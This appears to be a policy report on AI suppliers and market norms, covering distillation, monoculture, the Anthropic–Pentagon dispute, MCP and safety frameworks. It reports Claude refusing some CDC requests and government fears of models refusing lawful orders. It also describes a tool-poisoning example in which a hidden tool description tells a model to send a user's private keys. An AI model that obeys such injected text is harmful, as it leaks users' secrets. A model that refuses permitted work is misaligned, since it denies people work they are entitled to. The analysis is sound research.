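A supplier that hosts its own model has more ways to maintain a norm. Besides screening requests, it can correct a fault for every customer at once. If customers fine-tune the model on its machines, it can test the result before they use it. It can also make exceptions for trusted customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a supplier could host a filtered model and give only those customers access to a database of the missing knowledge, which would solve the vaccine company's problem. Hosting doesn't make safeguards secure, though. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found cheap ways around the screening.

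The supplier loses all these options once a customer downloads the model. What the supplier built in then lasts only if the customer has no reason, or no means, to remove it. An accounting firm would never pay to teach a filtered model about pathogens, but it might weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that such changes, deliberate or not, can make safety rules for upstream developers ineffective.

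The refusal experiments support Jensen Huang's point that open models help researchers improve safety. Cao and colleagues needed access to the models' internal activity to trace how refusals fail.

### Traits that pass through distillation

Distillation can transfer more than the abilities a follower wants to copy. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

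The original explanation was that the two models share their starting parameters, so a change that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers also pulls the rest of its behaviour towards the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, most with 160 million parameters. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers.

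| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits could therefore pass between unrelated models, but the effect was usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. For example, a Qwen student named cats 2.0 percent of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher and 1.2 percent of the time after.

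Nief and colleagues think even the effect between copies is fragile. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favourite animals when it was given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when it was given none. The effect also disappeared when they retrained all of the student's parameters. Tang and colleagues did get transfer that way, but with a much smaller model.

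Two companies that both build on Kimi K2.5 match the stronger case if one trains on the other's outputs. A Chinese laboratory that distils Claude into its own base model is closer to the weaker case. Hidden transfer is therefore an unreliable way for a supplier to spread a norm, but it could carry a fault between products that share a base. Visible habits, such as a polite tone, can pass in both cases because the training examples contain them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find hidden traits without knowing what to look for, which is to fine-tune the student separately on several of the teacher's datasets and look for a change that they all produce.

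### When products fail together

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm or model. Suppose qualified applicants each apply to three employers, and each employer has its own screening tool, which wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. If the tools' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is

$$0.10^3 = 0.001$$

or 10 applicants in 10,000. Now suppose all three employers switch to one shared model that wrongly rejects only 8 percent. Each employer makes fewer mistakes than before, but the same 800 people in 10,000 are shut out everywhere.

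Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would.

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. If the three original tools failed together half the time and independently otherwise, the chance of rejection everywhere would be

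$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0505$$

or 505 applicants in 10,000, which is much closer to the shared model's 800 than to 10. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

That correlation probably exaggerates the problem. If two forecasters with nothing in common each give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, both miss by 70 points in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes the general point that any measurement of monoculture depends on what one expects independent models to do.

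### Stolen keys

Attackers can sabotage shared software. In November 2026, they put two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that they published both within about half an hour. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) explains that installing either version was enough to expose a company's credentials, including those for its Microsoft cloud and GitHub accounts.

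A month earlier, attackers had done something similar to LiteLLM (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). LiteLLM lets an application call many suppliers' models through a single interface. Companies that installed it to avoid depending on one model supplier had added another shared dependency.

RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* compares supply-chain attacks to swapping the bolts in a trusted warehouse for defective ones, so every product built with them has the flaw. In the 2025 "Shai-Hulud" attack, a handful of compromised packages affected up to 25,000 software projects. Sharing also speeds up repairs, because one corrected version can serve everyone, but customers who have made their own copies still have to install it.

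### Aligned or misaligned together

Since 2020, some AI safety researchers have argued that advanced AI systems will probably be aligned or misaligned together. An aligned system tries to do what its developers and users intend. They expect most companies to license an existing model, because frontier models are so expensive to train, and those that train their own to tend to copy a method that has already worked. If the first advanced model has a hidden flaw in its goals, most other systems might then share it. Few aligned systems would be available to help control the flawed ones, which might cooperate easily because they are so similar. On this view, the first model's safety is critical even if AI develops gradually and many companies take part.

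Critics reply that companies can share a model but fine-tune it on very different data, and that alignment depends partly on that data. They also expect less capable systems to make clumsy mistakes that would warn people. Defenders of the argument answer that fine-tuning a very general system mostly directs it to a task without changing its underlying goals.

The refusal experiments give each side some support. Products built on the same Llama model complied with between 0.3 and 84.4 percent of harmful requests, so a shared base doesn't guarantee the same conduct. But the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests persisted in all 138 models. Refusing a request is much simpler than pursuing a goal, so these results can't settle the argument.

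### Safe parts in an unsafe product

A safe model doesn't guarantee a safe product. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give the example of an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. This brings in the company's crisis plan, which an open-weight model uses to write its reply, and a passing complaint about stress leads to a formal report. The language model followed the plan, so testing it alone might not reveal a problem.

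An evaluation of the whole system would send such messages through the finished product and record what each component received and passed on. Testing the product only from the outside can reveal the needless report, but not which component caused it or which company should fix it.

This is hard when each company sees only its own part, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A product with five components, each available in three versions, has $3^5 = 243$ possible configurations, and a supplier may update its component at any time.

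Even a single decision is harder to explain when several companies supply the components. Suppose a hiring tool relies on one company's résumé reader, which relies on another company's text extractor. To explain a rejection, the employer may have to combine explanations from every company involved. Cen and co-authors proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain of companies. If each additional company doubled the error, a chain of five would multiply it by 16. In their simulations, the combined explanations also overstated how much people would have to change to get a different decision. A single integrated laboratory has a safety advantage here, because it could access every component and examine the whole system directly.

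## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use of Claude and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon could reject the limits because other laboratories were willing to sell without them, although replacing Claude would take months. It then labeled Anthropic a national-security risk and ordered other companies to stop dealing with it, which no ordinary customer could do. Two courts have disagreed about whether that was legal, and the case was still open in late November 2026.

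### From contract to ultimatum

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued to obtain the documents, and the government released more than 400 pages with many passages blacked out. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts also provide for the companies and the military to exchange information.

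US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, military users had a looser usage policy than commercial customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself.

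In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He gave them 180 days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an analysis by procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026). Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard.

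Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Labeling Claude a danger to national security is hard to reconcile with forcing Anthropic to provide it because it is essential.

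Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Google, Nvidia and others reached agreements later.

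Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Who decides what a limit means

OpenAI's agreement also limits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Tillipman argues that the important difference between the two companies' positions is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted outright prohibitions that it could enforce. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government interprets.

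By March 2, OpenAI had amended its terms to state that, "consistent with applicable laws", its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". Tillipman notes that the reference to applicable laws may mean the ban goes no further than existing law. She also notes that, because of the word "intentionally", the ban may not cover information about Americans that turns up while the system is doing something else.

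| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's amended terms | Hegseth's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, consistent with the law | Any lawful use |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Whatever law and Pentagon policy allow | Any lawful use |
| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic has a say | Mainly the government | The government |
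| Vendor's technical control once deployed | None | OpenAI says it runs and updates its own filters | Not wanted |

Suppose an analyst asks a model to track a foreign agent using location records from a million phones, many of which belong to Americans. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could object that this is mass surveillance of Americans, whatever the analyst was looking for. Under OpenAI's terms, a Pentagon lawyer could answer that buying such records is legal and that the analyst was not trying to watch Americans. OpenAI could dispute that, but probably only after the analyst had finished.

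Anthropic had stronger wording than OpenAI but no way to enforce it (see the last row of the table). Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, behind filters it controls, with its own cleared staff involved. If those filters work as OpenAI describes, they could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a contract can't do.

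It isn't clear what would happen if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use. Hegseth had told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI if it had the best models, "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. In terms of the compliance condition, Altman was counting on the government to accept a burdensome rule in order to get a better model.

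Contract law gives a supplier little help. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 contract was an "other transaction" agreement, which is more flexible but gives the parties only the remedies they negotiate. The military also used Claude through Palantir's targeting software, so some of the relevant terms may be in a contract between Palantir and Anthropic. A supplier several steps upstream may have no direct agreement with the user it wants to restrict.

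### Should a vendor limit what a government does?

The government's main argument is about accountability, since voters choose the president and Congress but not Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* argues that Anthropic's prohibitions are so vague that they could give a private company authority over the Pentagon. In the phone example, an officer can't tell from the words "mass surveillance" how many phones are too many, and if the officer has to ask Anthropic, then Anthropic makes the decision. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

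The government also argues that depending on such a vendor is dangerous in itself. The America First Policy Institute says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". A new version of a model might refuse an order in a way no test had revealed.

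That worry has some basis, since in the experiments described earlier, chance differences in training changed how often models refused. But the same is true of any lab's model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. A vendor that updates its own filters, as OpenAI says it does, arguably has more control over a system in use than Anthropic had.

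Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. His argument resembles an aircraft maker's warning about how fast its plane can safely fly. The maker knows the product's weaknesses best, and customers usually want to know about them.

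Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance was mostly about rights. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He worried that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address". Agencies might lawfully collect many scattered records about a person and use AI to combine them, which no staff could have done by hand. If so, a promise to obey the law protects people less than it used to.

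Tests can help settle the argument about reliability, and that argument should weaken as models improve. The argument about surveillance is political, and being good at building models doesn't qualify a company to decide it. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should answer such questions, because contracts bind only the parties that sign them and can change without public debate. But until Congress acts, the term "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the officials who want to use the system.

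### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on March 9. Lin blocked one designation on March 26, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

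On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She distinguished declining to buy from punishing a seller. The Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and she never ordered it to keep using Claude. But Hegseth had also barred contractors from doing non-military business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. A critic quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* had similarly argued that the rational response was to cancel the contract and publicly explain why.

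Lin also found that the risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also wrote that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the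 majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

Lin had interpreted some of the same incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

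The disagreement comes partly from differences between the two laws. The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the appeals court refers to "any person" and includes someone who would "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. A contractor that openly builds limits into its product fits this second definition more easily. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, concluded that the law didn't authorise the designation, so she did not address the free-speech question.

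The courts conflict directly on free speech. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years without losing business, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin reasoned that the two limits had been in place for about two years without causing problems, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

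The dates can't settle this, because February 27 was both the day after Amodei's statement and the day of the deadline. Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24, before the statement, which gives some support to Katsas's reading, although the dispute was already in the news by then. Michael's memo supports Lin's reading, since it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown.

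On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA similarly warned that the ruling creates new uncertainty for contractors. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

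### What the dispute changed

The Pentagon kept its access to advanced AI, but switching from Claude was slow and incomplete. The military reportedly still used Claude in operations in Iran on the day of the designation. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. In April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. Although the Pentagon had substitutes for Claude in general, it may have had none for the newest abilities of Anthropic's models.

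A customer that needs six months to switch vendors would normally be in a weak bargaining position. Anthropic didn't try to exploit this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. Exploiting it might not have worked, since the government could have used the Defense Production Act to keep Claude running.

The Pentagon's terms spread further among other suppliers than Anthropic's did, because Hegseth's order applied to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. But Anthropic's refusal did affect OpenAI's wording. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Within days, OpenAI added its surveillance clause. It also announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.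 These changes resulted from pressure by employees and consumers. Anthropic had no contract with OpenAI through which it could have demanded them.

Civilian agencies initially followed the president's order. The Treasury, the State Department and others cut off Claude within days, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, removed it from a shared AI service. Lin's orders lifted that ban. As a result, MeriTalk reported in April, Anthropic could still work with agencies other than the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

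A GSA proposal could have a broader effect than the ban. Its draft contract clause, as Tillipman described it in March, would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases and forbid AI systems to refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". An agency might want this because, as the CDC episode shows, a health agency has good reasons to ask questions that a commercial model refuses. But the CDC got what it needed through an exception, without a general rule against refusals. If the GSA adopted the clause as drafted, a supplier would have to give up its own limits or lose the whole federal market.

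The designation threatened to cost Anthropic much more in other business than the contract was worth. The contract could bring in at most $100 million a year, about 1 percent of the company's annualised revenue of $9 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's maximum annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

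Anthropic's revenue nevertheless reached $17 billion in the third quarter, which suggests that it could afford the loss of Pentagon work alone. This doesn't show that the threat was empty, because Lin had blocked most of the measures from late March.

### A buyer with unusual powers

The outcome fits the compliance condition. The Pentagon considered Anthropic's limits burdensome and could buy from companies without them, so it dropped Anthropic. But Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic suggests that he might have rejected the limits even if every laboratory had insisted on them. One case isn't enough to tell whether the availability of other suppliers or his willingness to override the limits mattered more. A better test would be a case in which several suppliers set the same limit and the government had no power to override them.

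Ordinary customers have no such powers. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could close its account, but it couldn't make its suppliers do the same. The case therefore provides little evidence of how much control a laboratory has over commercial customers, but it may affect how laboratories treat governments. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, a supplier deciding whether to refuse has to consider that it could lose its other defence customers as well as the contract.

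The two limits also still apply to everyone else who uses Claude. Anthropic loses almost nothing by this, because hardly any private company wants to run autonomous weapons or watch a whole population. Such limits matter mainly for government customers, which have the most ways to resist them.

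## Have safety-minded companies' practices become market norms?

Some safety-minded companies' practices have become market norms, mostly those that involve little sacrifice or that governments later required. Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools became an industry standard within about a year because it saved everyone work. Most leading developers now publish a written safety framework, but they can weaken these frameworks, and several have. Slowing down, which involves the most sacrifice, has hardly spread, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down together.

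### A standard that saved everyone work

An AI application that books meetings needs a connection to a calendar, and one that answers sales questions needs a connection to a database. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing, so ten applications and 100 tools could need 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. If every application and tool supports the same protocol, developers need only 10 + 100 = 110 implementations.

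Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for free in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a small program called an MCP server, which lists what the tool can do. The application passes this list to its model, and the model outputs a request for whichever action is needed.

Microsoft and OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, and Google DeepMind announced its support in April. OpenAI's Sam Altman explained in a short post that people loved it. Each new server made the protocol more useful to every application, so a rival protocol would have had to start with no tools. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The software kits had 97 million monthly downloads, though many were probably by automated systems.

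That month Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The transfer reassured competitors that Anthropic could not later change the protocol to favour Claude. The Stack reported that eight companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over the fund's direction and budget. The fund has since announced 97 more members.

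MCP spread partly because Anthropic gave up the chance to use it as leverage. A company whose tools all work through MCP can easily switch them from Anthropic's model to another, so the standard slightly weakened Anthropic's power to set other rules for its customers.

### Popular before it was secure

The first version of MCP had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting to it. A revision in March 2025 added one but left it optional. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. Its researchers checked 119 of them by hand, and every one revealed its list of tools without asking for a login.

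Researchers at Invariant Labs had demonstrated a subtler weakness in April. They wrote a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but its description contained hidden instructions for the model to read the user's private keys and send them along with the numbers. The model read the whole description, while the user saw only a simple request to add. In September 2025, the security company Koi found a real case in an MCP server for sending email. The server had worked as advertised through 15 versions, until its developer added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address.

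Every developer followed MCP's message format because a program that gets it wrong won't connect. They could leave security for later because a program without a login check still connects, often faster. The foundation can publish a safer version, but it can't make the owners of 10,000 servers install it.

### Written safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for judging when a model has become dangerous and what to do then. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards for models that crossed them. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

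| Date | Step | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | Its own choice, with help from outside evaluators |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a framework | Imitation and a British government request |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework | Imitation, days before the Seoul summit |
| May 2024 | 16 companies promise frameworks at Seoul | Government pressure |
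| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Law |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Law |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks closely resemble Anthropic's, with similar thresholds and matching safeguards. But outside organizations encouraged this imitation. The evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, had worked on the idea with Anthropic and was promoting it to other laboratories. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

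At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more signed later. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories, so 60 percent of the signatories had kept a promise that mainly required writing a document. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

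The effect of employee pressure is harder to isolate. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI announced a new board safety committee 11 days later. The timing suggests a connection, though the company may have already planned the committee.

Law had the most effect on companies that might not otherwise have adopted these practices. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither can opt out of SB 53, which requires any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois passed its own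 safety law in July 2026, and Anthropic was the first major laboratory to endorse it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The early adopters probably helped these laws pass, because it was hard to argue that the requirement was impossible when several companies were already meeting it.

### What the frameworks contain

In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, 17 percentage points above the highest actual score. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and didn't specify what capability would make the company stop.

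Companies also copied each other's escape clauses. In October 2024, Anthropic added a note that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision presented its security measures as recommendations for the industry, which would protect society only if everyone adopted them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

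In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It promised regular public risk reports instead, and argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic first promised to pause.

SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Most companies now follow the norm of having a framework and keeping to it, which the law also enforces, but each company still decides how strict its framework should be.

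Safety frameworks have still changed some conduct. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against biological misuse for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after deciding it could no longer rule out the risk. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. These safeguards block few ordinary requests, so they cost the companies little.

### Free tools and the safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making a system safe. Free tools can lower it because many companies need the same software to test their models.

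Suppose a testing system costs $5 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and a developer expects the tests to save it $2 million a year by catching faults early. In the first year, building its own would cost $6 million, so it doesn't bother. If somebody gives the software away and connecting it costs $200,000, the first year costs $1.2 million and testing is worthwhile. If 20 developers would otherwise each have built a system, sharing one saves $91 million:

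$$20 \times 5 - (5 + 20 \times 0.2) = 91$$

Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a system for testing AI models, in May 2024. METR moved its testing to Inspect, and Anthropic used it to build Petri, which it released for free in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model to play the user in long simulated conversations and another to score the tested model for deception and other bad behaviour. The institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also ran Petri on 14 models from several developers, so it can help outsiders compare rival companies' models.

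Companies share filters as well. Nvidia made one of its safety filters by fine-tuning Meta's Llama Guard, an open-weight model that detects harmful text. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight filters under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. A customer writes its own rules in plain English, and the filter classifies each message according to them. This makes a policy easier to enforce without spreading OpenAI's policy, since a games company and a bank can give the same filter different rules.

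It is harder to find evidence that one frontier laboratory relies on another's tool when deciding whether to release a model. Free software also doesn't remove most of the burden of making a model safe, because a developer that finds a serious fault still has to spend time fixing it or lose sales by holding the model back.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to be careful

Suppose two laboratories each have a new model ready, and whichever is ahead earns $2 billion a month from its lead. If only one waits two months for more testing, its rival earns $4 billion. If both wait, neither falls behind, so both might gladly sign an agreement to delay.

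But their customers would have to use the old models for two more months, at the old prices. US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal whatever the reason. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety is a weak defence even under that rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by saying that cheap work would be dangerous. The Court held that competitors can't justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

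A joint delay could count as a limit on output, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Even sharing information makes company lawyers nervous. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious about discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. In late 2024, US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

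The bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in July 2026, would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address listed dangers, including biological weapons, serious threats to infrastructure and a substantial loss of human control over AI. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers, and to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

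Congress has used this approach before. In 2014, federal agencies announced that companies could share information about cyberattacks. Companies still hesitated, so Congress passed a law in 2015 to reassure them. But Just Security's writers are not neutral, since their institute advised the bill's sponsors. Much of the evidence that antitrust fear is the main obstacle also comes from the companies, and those that don't want to slow down have an incentive to blame the law.

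Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

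The political reception has been hostile too, although senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

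Antitrust law restricts imitation far less than it restricts agreements between competitors. A laboratory can adopt and publish a waiting period on its own, and a competitor can independently decide to do the same. Congress can also require every laboratory to adopt one.

### Asking for a speed limit

More than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed slowing development. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and said that some coordination between companies would need government support. Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call.

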